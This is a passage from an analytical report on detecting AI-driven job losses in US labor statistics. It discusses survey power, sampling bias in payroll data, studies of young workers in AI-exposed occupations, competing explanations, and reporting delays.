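D converts exposure into the share of working time spent with AI. It is 0.46 for this comparison, so an occupation with an exposure of 0.5 uses AI for 23 percent of its hours. The fall in employment per unit of AI time, q, is unknown. AI has no net effect on employment if q is 0, while a q of 0.36 means employment falls by as much as the reported time savings.

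Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab comparison from the survey's own records. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent more than in the less exposed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. Their figures imply an exposure difference of about 0.28 between the two groups, so full conversion would have produced a relative fall of roughly 0.36 × 0.46 × 0.28, or 4.6 percent, which is just inside the interval. On the scale of q, the interval runs from −0.58 to 0.39, so it excludes values above 0.39 but doesn't exclude 0.36.

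This does not make full conversion likely. The best estimate of q is −0.10, which would mean that exposed occupations gained jobs. But the interval is wide enough to imply a standard error of about 3.2 percent, and 2.8 times that is 9 percent, nearly double the fall that full conversion would cause. If employers had turned all the savings into lower employment, a comparison this noisy would have found a significant decline only about 30 percent of the time.

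The 9 percent is also larger than the detectable fall of about 6 percent that the formula gives, from sample size alone, for two groups of 12,000 people at two dates. Meng and Chen calculate their interval by repeatedly redrawing whole groups of occupations instead of individual people, which allows for events that affect everyone in an occupation at once, such as a slump in construction. Interviewing more people in the same occupations would not remove the error that such events cause.

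The result depends most on the assumption that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure. If they rise more steeply, the exposed occupations use more AI than assumed, and full conversion would have had a larger effect. A slope 10 percent steeper would be just enough to rule out full conversion. But across 22 broad occupational groups, the measured slope is only 0.23 times the proportional one, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If the same held for individual occupations, the upper limit on q would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7, and the null result would exclude almost nothing. The 22 groups are too coarse to show whether it does hold.

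The model also assumes that q is the same in every occupation and that other influences on employment are unrelated to exposure. It ignores movement between the groups. A displaced copywriter who takes a job in a shop lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, which exaggerates the relative decline. The time savings are estimates by workers aged 18 to 64 of their own savings. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made several choices about the data after seeing the relevant results.

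The small gap between 0.39 and 0.36 matters less than it may seem. Subtracting the trend from 2015 to 2019 changes the limit to 0.38. An earlier version of that calculation, with 499 simulated samples, appeared to exclude full conversion, but the version with almost 2 million did not. A limit of 0.35 would hardly have been more reassuring, since it would still have been consistent with employers converting nearly all the savings.

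Two other comparisons leave at least as much room for an undetected effect. The first, a design by Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford payroll researchers, has a detection limit of 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35. The second uses the *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, an annual survey of employers, to compare growth in 686 occupations. Its standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before it could detect an effect as small as the full-conversion benchmark. If all the error came from sampling, that would take four to eight times as much data.

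*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are not losing jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones. This is compatible with the null results from other recent studies. Meng and Chen estimate that the unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers widened by 0.21 percentage points, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.58. Even with three years of pooled data, their minimum detectable effect is about 0.5 points. (Anthropic's researchers put theirs at about 1 point in a similar comparison.) A real widening of 0.2 points would usually be too small for this test to detect.

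It may also have nothing to do with AI. When Meng and Chen ran the same calculation for late 2015 to early 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the gap widened by 0.31 points. That estimate is not significant either, but it is a reason not to read much into the later one.

### Choosing whom to sample

In a simple random sample, the error is easy to calculate and shrinks predictably as the sample grows. Its weakness is waste. Most of the people it reaches are not in the group of interest. To detect a 1-point widening of the unemployment gap among workers aged 22 to 25, with the design effect unchanged, a survey would need

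n = 2.8² × 1.5 × 0.07 × 0.93 × 4 / 0.01² ≈ 30,600

respondents in each group, about 34 times as many as the Current Population Survey has now. Enlarging the whole survey 34-fold is out of the question.

The usual remedy is oversampling, in which the survey deliberately selects more people from the exposed occupations and gives each of them a smaller weight in the national figures. Detecting a widening of 2 points would take about 7,700 people in each group, which is expensive but feasible. These people are hard to find because address lists do not record occupations. A survey could re-interview people who have recently finished their time in the Current Population Survey, whose occupations are already known. That would still miss graduates who have never had a job, so the survey would also need a separate sample drawn from university records.

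In a rotating panel, the same people answer several times before others replace them. The Current Population Survey interviews a household for four months, skips eight, and then interviews it for four more. Three-quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next, which makes changes easier to measure because some of the chance differences between people cancel out. In BLS's example for unemployed men, the standard error of a monthly change is 1.10 times that of a single month's figure, compared with about 1.41 times for independent samples. A panel also records who has lost a job and who has found one, so an analyst can tell a rise in layoffs from slower hiring.

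Repeated interviews also have drawbacks. Measured unemployment tends to be highest in a household's first interview, perhaps because people learn which answers lead to more questions. This bias hardly affects the trend as long as the rotation stays constant. A panel also adds few new people each month, so it takes longer than fresh samples to estimate a level precisely.

Health agencies often use sentinel sites, a small number of clinics that report in detail and quickly. Many countries follow influenza in this way. A labor version might follow 20 university careers offices, each reporting on 1,000 graduates. That looks like a sample of 20,000, but graduates of one university face the same local employers and have similar degrees. The design effect for such clusters is

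deff = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of people at each site and r is the correlation between people at the same site. If r is only 0.02, the design effect is about 21, and the 20,000 graduates are worth about 950 independent ones. Recruiting 20 more universities would help far more than doubling the number of graduates at each.

Sentinel sites are still useful for early warning because they can show a change within weeks in the places where an effect is likely to begin. They cannot give a national rate, and they will show nothing if the organizers have guessed wrong about where AI displacement starts.

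### Why millions of records can mislead

Payroll companies hold records on millions of workers, so for them sampling error is negligible. Their customers, however, are not a random selection of employers. Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician and not the Meng of Meng and Chen, published a formula in 2018 that shows how much this matters. For any average calculated from part of a population,

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

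Here f is the fraction of the population in the file, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the file. The correlation is zero if people in the file have the same average as everyone else. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for every sample, whatever the collection method.

Take a payroll file with 4.6 million of the country's 160 million workers, and suppose ρ is 0.005. To see how small that is, imagine that 10 percent of all workers are in exposed occupations. The file covers 3.13 percent of them and 2.85 percent of everyone else. Hardly anybody would notice such an imbalance. Yet

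error = 0.005 × √(0.971/0.029) × 0.3 = 0.0087,

so the file shows 10.9 percent of workers in exposed occupations instead of 10 percent. The usual formula for a random sample of 4.6 million would give a standard error of 0.014 points, about one-sixtieth of the actual error.

Setting the error equal to that of a simple random sample gives the number of random draws that would do as well:

equivalent random sample = [f/(1 − f)] / ρ² = 0.0296 / 0.000025 ≈ 1,200.

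For estimating a level, 4.6 million records therefore carry about as much information as 1,200 people chosen at random. Adding records helps little unless the file covers nearly everyone. Random selection works so well because it keeps ρ tiny, typically about 0.00008 in a population of 160 million.

Users of payroll data can fairly reply that they mostly care about changes. If the file shows 10.9 percent when the true share is 10, and still overstates it by 0.9 points a year later, subtracting one year's figure from the other removes the error. Only the tiny random error of a very large sample remains. Such a file can reveal small changes in narrow groups that no household survey could detect, and comparing younger and older workers within the same firms removes still more of the bias.

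But the bias cancels only if it stays constant, and it may not. Suppose the payroll company loses a few technology customers to a competitor, so that exposed workers are no more likely than others to be in the file. Their share of the file falls from 10.9 to 10 percent, and 8 percent of the jobs in exposed occupations seem to have vanished, although nobody has been dismissed.

Analysts can guard against this by following only firms that stay in the file throughout, but that leaves out start-ups, which create many jobs, and firms that close. This method also fails if staying in the file depends on the outcome being measured. For example, a firm that shrinks after adopting AI might move to a cheaper payroll service and take its job losses out of the data.

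Even a stable set of firms can give a wrong national estimate. If the payroll company's customers are larger and adopt AI sooner than other employers, their employment may be falling faster. The file would then be correct for those firms but overstate the national decline. Nobody can calculate ρ from the file alone, because that requires knowing the true national figure. The practical solution is to check the file regularly against a smaller random sample or a complete count, such as the records of unemployment insurance taxes that nearly all employers pay.

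### What happened with COVID-19

In 2021 several organizations surveyed American adults about whether they had been vaccinated. Records of doses given soon provided the true figure, and Bradley and colleagues used it to measure each survey's error in a paper published in *Nature* that year. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and in May their survey overestimated the share with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 respondents a week but came much closer. Ipsos recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses and gave people without internet access a way to take part.

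A correlation of only about 0.01 produced the Facebook survey's 17-point error. By Meng's formula, the survey's 250,000 responses gave an estimate about as accurate as 10 random responses would have. Its standard margin of error was a fraction of a point.

The Facebook survey overstated the increase in vaccination as well as the level, because its error was small in January, when few people had been vaccinated, and grew as vaccination spread. Its designers replied that they had built it to follow trends and compare places, not to give exact levels, but a bias that grows does not cancel when one measures change. Meng's formula shows one reason the error grew. The standard deviation σ of a yes-or-no question is small when almost everyone gives the same answer and largest when answers are evenly split, so even a constant ρ produces a growing error as a rare event becomes common. AI displacement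 would also start out rare, so a payroll or usage file that is accurate early on could become less so as displacement spreads.

England had much better data on infections because it paid for random samples. The Office for National Statistics invited randomly chosen households to take regular swab tests, whether or not anyone had symptoms. A second study, REACT-1, run by Imperial College London, drew names at random from the National Health Service's list of patients. In its first round, in May 2020, 159 of about 120,000 swabs were positive, or 0.13 percent. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would probably have included one positive swab or none.

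These surveys mattered most when people's testing habits changed. Free testing for most people in England ended on April 1, 2022, and reported cases dropped. From those reports alone, no one could tell how much of the drop came from fewer infections and how much from fewer tests. The Office for National Statistics, whose survey did not depend on people seeking a test, had just estimated that a record 7.6 percent of people in England were infected. Counts of benefit claims would have a similar problem if laid-off workers became less likely to file.

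Inviting people at random is not enough if few of them respond. The Household Pulse Survey also chose its addresses at random, but only 6 to 8 percent of the households responded, and its estimates were nearly as far off as the Facebook survey's. REACT-1 got usable swabs from fewer than a third of the people it invited. The Current Population Survey has a much higher response rate, in the upper 60s percent, but the rate is falling. Losing respondents makes the estimates noisier and may also bias them. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics met its precision goals for the monthly jobs report from 2020 to 2025, although the bureau relaxed one of them during the pandemic. GAO still considers falling response rates a risk to the quality of the data.

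The bureau wants to let people answer online. People may describe their search for work differently on a screen than to an interviewer, which could move the unemployment rate with no change in the labor market. BLS therefore proposes to run a second survey of about 40,000 eligible households alongside the existing one for 18 months, then add those households to the main sample. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. If all the households were added and response rates held, the minimum detectable effect would fall by about 23 percent. For exposed workers aged 22 to 25, the smallest detectable widening of the unemployment gap would fall from 5.8 percentage points to about 4.5.

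## Young workers in exposed occupations as an early indicator

British coal miners used to carry canaries underground because carbon monoxide affects a small bird sooner than a person. The bird was also easy to watch, and little else in a mine was likely to make it collapse. Several American states use chickens in a similar way, keeping them outdoors and testing their blood for antibodies to West Nile virus. The antibodies can show that infected mosquitoes are present before anyone falls ill.

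A good sentinel group reacts to the hazard before other groups do, in a way that is easy to measure and that other causes rarely produce. For AI displacement, the most common choice is workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high exposure scores.

There are reasons to expect AI to affect these workers first. Language models learn mostly from written material, and Erik Brynjolfsson explains in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that this overlaps with what new graduates bring to a job, while older workers also have knowledge that nobody has written down. Employers can also stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. But Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that AI may instead make inexperienced workers more productive, which would give employers a reason to keep hiring them.

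Some data sources measure young workers in exposed occupations better than others. The Current Population Survey could miss a relative fall of nearly 20 percent in their employment, but the payroll sample that Stanford researchers use includes roughly 340,000 workers of this age.

The group also reacts quickly, because nobody stays in it for more than four years. About nine in ten people aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were under 22 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their number in an occupation therefore depends mostly on recent hiring, and anything that slows hiring will reduce it. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, it hires and dismisses nobody. Everyone gets a year older, which leaves no 22-year-olds, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay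 the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

If employment falls among young workers but holds steady among older ones, the cause may be AI or an ordinary hiring freeze. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) notes that young adults are often the first to feel a slowdown in hiring. An indicator group should rarely be affected by other causes, and this is the hardest condition for young workers to meet.

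### The Stanford payroll study

The evidence for using this group comes mainly from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people. The researchers keep only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026 (a balanced panel). These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 in any month. About 30 percent of the records lack a job title, and the researchers fill in missing titles where they can from the same worker's other months.

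They rank occupations by the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divide them into five groups, or quintiles. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19,

so employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations saw employment grow by about 10 percent. Employment in the whole sample rose by 6 percent, and the researchers find no sign of widespread displacement.

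The shortfall came from less hiring. The departure rate of young workers fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The headline figure has risen with each version of the study, but the method has changed too.

| Version | Data through | Headline decline | Method | Shortfall by the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
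| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Comparison within firms | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Comparison within firms | Not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of growth | 19% |

Measured consistently, the gap widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months, not by 6.

The comparison within firms uses a regression with a separate term for each firm in each month. If a software company halves all its hiring because sales have dropped, that term accounts for the decline. The estimate includes only the additional decline among the company's exposed young workers, relative to its less exposed ones. This rules out many other explanations, but not a shock that hits particular occupations in every firm.

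For the August 2026 version, the researchers improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores. The simple comparison hardly changed. The estimates within firms still point to a decline, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these have become more sensitive to the choice of specification. This makes them less stable than the simple comparison, although they protect better against shocks to particular companies.

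The revision also changed the account of the period before ChatGPT. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models were widely used. With data back to 2018, they now report that it did. Employment among young workers in the most exposed quintile rose about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its starting level, so a return to the pre-pandemic level cannot explain the whole decline.

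Because ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13 percent in the ADP sample but only 2 percent in the survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 percent in the ADP sample and 21 percent in the survey. The results differed most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell behind by 7 percent in the ADP sample but moved ahead by 25 percent in the survey.

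Part of the difference may arise because the Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024. Without weights, the gap in the survey is 5 percent instead of 2 percent. Still, this comparison gives little support for applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country, and much more for a decline in white-collar industries.

### The monthly dashboard

Stanford and ADP now update the main results every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a sample of 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in more than 730 occupations in November 2022. The occupations are divided by their exposure to AI into five groups, each with the same number of occupations. The share of workers in each group ranges from 6.4 percent in the least exposed to 38.3 percent in the most exposed.

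The latest reading from Stanford Digital Economy Lab, published on October 21, 2026, gives separate growth rates for women and men.

| Employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Yearly rate since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |

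Employment in the most exposed occupations was falling faster than before. But the gap between the quintiles had narrowed, from 5.8 to 1.8 percentage points a year for women and from 5.2 to 4.2 for men, because employment growth among young people had also worsened in the least exposed occupations. The effect of AI would therefore have seemed to be growing to anyone who followed only the exposed occupations, but shrinking to anyone who followed the gap. The least exposed quintile is small, so its growth rate may be erratic, and the gap in the broader comparison behind the 19 percent figure was still widening in June. People who set up a monitoring system should decide in advance which of these measures to use.

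Because the dashboard includes only firms with five years of records at ADP, it leaves out recent start-ups and firms that closed or changed payroll provider. If a graduate joins a two-year-old AI company instead of an established bank, the dashboard shows one fewer hire at the bank but doesn't count the one at the start-up. Firms that survive also tend to grow faster than average, which pushes the employment figures up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, which is reassuring about the choice of panel. However, their sample includes few firms with under ten employees, so new small businesses are still scarce in the data.

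### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, consider the rate increases the most plausible cause of the decline. In their data on US job advertisements, vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would have followed with a delay, as people left and employers did not replace them. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring also began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and concluded that "it's something else."

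Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. By then, companies had been able to build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software for only about three months, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered the security guarantees that large firms want, did not yet exist. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Google's economists may not be neutral, because Google sells AI, but it is hard to see how AI could have caused much of a decline that came so early.

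It is less clear whether interest rates caused the decline. They could have done so only if higher rates hurt exposed occupations more than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed, and argue that these industries are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) by estimating how strongly past changes in interest rates affected employment in each occupation. On average, the effect was smaller in more exposed occupations. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the relative decline in employment among the most exposed young workers, from 17.9 to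 17.8 percentage points.

This test is weaker than it looks because the estimates come from before 2020, reflect mainly goods-producing industries and do not distinguish young workers from old, so they might miss an effect on junior office jobs. The gap kept widening for years, including after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which is better evidence against rates as the main cause.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, provides a check using the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These come from administrative records that match workers to their employers, so they do not depend on which employers use ADP. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed industries, while it stayed stable in less exposed ones. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline,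 which leaves most of it unexplained.

The data cover industries, not occupations, so a young accountant at a hospital counts as a hospital worker. The hiring rate can also mislead a monitor. It had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk, and the number of hires was still reduced.

### Remote work, technology firms and education

Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work may explain the fall in junior hiring that others attribute to AI. In their data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements, junior workers' share of hiring fell in exposed occupations, but most of the link with AI exposure disappeared once they controlled for remote work. New employees learn a lot from the people sitting near them, so a firm whose staff work from home may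 prefer to hire people who already know the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not get that result from the payroll data. Controlling for remote work reduces their estimate only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also find slower growth among young workers in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Even when they follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a decline. However, Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and classify workers by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data and classify them by age. A 35-year-old who changes careers may therefore be junior by role but not by age. The disagreement remains unresolved, and remote work and AI may also act together if firms that went remote were quicker to adopt AI.

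A slump in technology hiring is an easier explanation to test. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterward, and a change to US tax law in 2022 stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Both could have reduced the number of junior programmers. But when the Stanford researchers exclude all computer occupations, their estimate hardly changes, and when they exclude technology firms, it becomes only slightly smaller. The slump may therefore explain much of the decline in jobs for young programmers, but not the wider pattern across exposed occupations.

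Controlling for education makes the most difference. Adding the share of college graduates in each occupation as a control cuts the estimated decline from 18 percentage points to 9 (standard error about 5). In the panel that starts in 2021, the same control cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

Something unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the control correctly removes its effect. Or AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. Exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of people have degrees, which supports the second explanation. But EIG's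 *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that employment rates of young adults at every level of education have grown more slowly than those of older workers, which suggests a problem wider than AI.

### Whether the decline follows the use of AI

All these comparisons rely on exposure scores, which measure what AI could do. If AI is responsible, the decline should be largest where people use it to replace work. Some payroll evidence fits this. Using records of how people use the AI model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to the model, but they find no such relationship in occupations where people mostly work together with it. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to their labor force. In the Current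 Population Survey, however, Meng and Chen find that the estimated difference between the two kinds of use is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A more direct test is to compare employers that have adopted AI with those that have not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records through December 2024. Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations there too, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. They conclude that firms' adoption of AI was not driving the trend. According to a summary from RFBerlin, the institute that published the paper, 43 percent of the workers had employers who encouraged chatbots and 6 percent had employers who banned them.

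This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, though it has limits. Many workers used chatbots without their employers' encouragement, including 41 percent of those whose employers had no policy, so the comparison is between more and less use. It would also miss jobs lost at firms whose competitors adopted AI. Figures that Meng and Chen take from the Danish paper imply that the comparison could have missed a loss of about 4 percent of young workers' jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, though a loss of 15 or 20 percent would have been hard to miss. The records also stop at the end of 2024, before AI systems could do many of the longer tasks they could do in 2026.

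Evidence from American firms suggests the opposite. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites work by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger that found junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those already planning to employ fewer juniors may have been the most eager to adopt it.

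### When an alarm would have sounded

The date of an alarm depends on which series a monitor had been watching.

| Measure of young workers in exposed jobs | When the decline appears |
|---|---|
| Hires in administrative records (Tucker) | Just after November 2022 |
| Payroll employment, simple comparison (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | First half of 2023 |
| Payroll employment, compared within firms (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 |
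| Household survey (Meng and Chen) | Between July 2025 and September 2026 |

These dates are when the events happened, but the data became available later. The first version of the Stanford study appeared only in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

Anyone who raised an alarm in 2023 would have been right that young workers were losing ground but probably wrong to blame AI for most of it. The Stanford researchers largely accept this in their February 2026 reply on interest rates. They report that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. AI is a much more plausible cause from 2024 onward, because more firms were using it and the gap kept growing. Even so, the 2023 alarm would not deserve much credit for foresight, because it would have come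 too early.

The household survey would have been slower to show a decline. According to Meng and Chen, young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations was about 2 percent lower between November 2022 and June 2025, well within the range of chance, and about 12 percent lower over the following 15 months. Even then, the number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed, and the relative decline came from employment growth in the other groups. When every combination of occupation and state gets equal weight, the decline shrinks to 2 percent and is no longer statistically significant.

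### The same decline after 2001 and 2008

Data from before a hazard existed show how often a sentinel group gives false alarms. Meng and Chen apply today's exposure scores to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators from 2000 onward, in the 21 states with data for the whole period. They calculate how much employment of workers aged 22 to 24 changed in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtract the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44.

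| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative decline of young workers in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| Change in their employment | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Change for older workers in exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |

Generative AI had nothing to do with the first two declines, which were about as large as the recent one. Industries with high exposure scores seem to be those that cut back on junior staff in hard times, whatever the reason.

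An alarm set to go off whenever this relative measure fell by more than 10 percent over about three years would have gone off after 2001, after 2008 and again recently. It would not have gone off in normal times. Across 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2008–09 recession, nearly all the changes were between −8 and +9 percent. The alarm's positive predictive value for AI-driven job loss is 33 percent if AI caused the recent decline and zero if it did not. Three alarms are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that this measure cannot identify AI as the cause without other evidence.

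Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure scores among industries at random to see how often chance would produce a decline as large as the recent one. It did so in about 0.2% of trials when they shuffled scores across all industries, but in about 12% when they shuffled only within broad sectors, such as finance. So the method cannot clearly separate exposure to AI from other things that affected the same sectors. Tucker finds the link between exposure and lower youth employment within most sectors, which is some reason to think exposure matters anyway.

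The bottom row of the table suggests a more specific alarm. In both recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. A rule that required young workers' employment to fall while older workers' employment held steady would not have raised an alarm in 2001 or 2008 but would have raised one in the recent period. The rule would be easy to apply, but it is based on the same three episodes it is supposed to explain. It would also raise an alarm if employers stopped hiring for any reason without dismissing anyone, as in Iscenko and Curto Millet's imaginary occupation. The American labor market of 2023 to 2026 looked much like that, with few layoffs and slow hiring.

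## Reporting delays and how to estimate what has not yet been reported

The first Stanford payroll study appeared almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Research took most of that time, but there would still be two delays even if a monitor published every figure the day it arrived. The first is between a firm adopting AI and a worker losing a job. The second, the only one statistical agencies can shorten, is between the job loss and a published figure.

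### From adoption to job loss

Suppose an insurer installs a claims chatbot in January 2026. Managers test it for five months, decide in June that they need fewer clerks, and give some of them 60 days' notice on July 1. Those clerks leave on August 30, and the insurer pays them severance every payday until the end of November.

A clerk who starts looking for work at once counts as unemployed in the September household survey, published on October 2. The payroll survey counts people who receive ongoing severance pay as employed, so the same clerk's job loss first appears in its December figure, due in early January 2027. The loss becomes visible nine months after adoption in the household survey and twelve months after adoption in the payroll survey. In some states, severance also postpones unemployment benefits, which may delay the clerk's claim.

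If the insurer stops hiring instead, the delay depends on how quickly people leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) reports that departures in July 2026 were 3.2 percent of employment across the economy, but only 1.6 percent in finance and insurance. At those rates, a complete hiring freeze would take a little over three months to shrink the average workforce by 10 percent, and about six and a half months in finance and insurance, one of the industries where people expect AI to matter most.

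### From job loss to published figures

The table below follows a worker who lost a job on Tuesday, September 15, 2026, received no severance, and filed for benefits the same week.

| Source | Frequency | Usual lag | Later revisions | First figures to include the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims | Weekly | 5 days after the week ends | The following week; seasonal factors yearly | September 24, 2026 |
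| Household survey (CPS) | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the survey week | Seasonal factors yearly; no benchmark | November 6, 2026 |
| Payroll survey (CES) | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the pay period | Two monthly revisions, then a benchmark each February | November 6, 2026 |
| Job openings and turnover (JOLTS) | Monthly | About a month after the month ends | The following month; five years of data each year | Early November 2026 |
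| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) | Quarterly | 5 to 6 months after the quarter ends | One to four, depending on the quarter | About June 2027 |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Quarterly | 4 to 6 months at best | Earlier quarters can change with each release | 2027 at the earliest |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Yearly | 10 to 11 months after the May reference date | None as a rule | Spring 2028 |

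Reference dates add to the lag. Both monthly surveys cover the week or pay period that includes the 12th, so a job lost on the 15th doesn't show up until the following month's data. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) cites one expert who said that the business closures of March 2020 were not fully visible until the jobs report published in May.

The two sources with the most useful detail are also the slowest, and their lags can be longer than people usually quote. Beech gives a lag of 4 to 6 months for the records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, but the Census Bureau (2026) illustrated its release for the first quarter of 2026 with national hiring figures for the last quarter of 2024, at least a year earlier. Beech gives about 6 months for the occupational statistics, but Goldschlag notes that the 2024 figures, which describe May 2024, came out in April 2025. Each year's estimates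 also pool about three years of survey responses, which makes sudden changes in an occupation harder to detect.

Occasionally the data never arrive. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Census Bureau conducted no household interviews for October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the missing data were not collected later, so there is no unemployment rate for October and no estimate for the fourth quarter. The payroll survey does have an October figure, because employers could look up their payrolls afterward. The household survey's response rate in November was 64.0 percent, the lowest on record. The change in the unemployment rate needed for statistical significance rose from 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points, partly because the comparison spanned two months.

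### Fewer replies

Response rates were falling in both the household and payroll surveys long before the shutdown. GAO reports that the payroll survey's rate fell from 62 to 42 percent between 2015 and 2025. In April 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics relaxed its precision standard for the household survey, raising the smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate that has to be statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

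Lower survey precision delays detection, just as slow reporting does. Twenty years ago, one month of data from the household survey was enough to detect a 0.18-point change in the unemployment rate. BLS says this now takes two months of data.

A low response rate is a different problem from late responses. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) distinguishes the payroll survey's response rate, which is calculated over every employer in the sample, from its collection rate, which is calculated over only those that take part and have replied in the past six months. In 2024 the collection rate averaged 60.4 percent at the first release, 89 percent at the second and 90.9 percent at the third. Late replies cause much of the monthly revision, and analysts can study their pattern. Employers that refuse to take part never reply, so correcting for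 delay cannot recover what they would have reported.

### How payroll figures change

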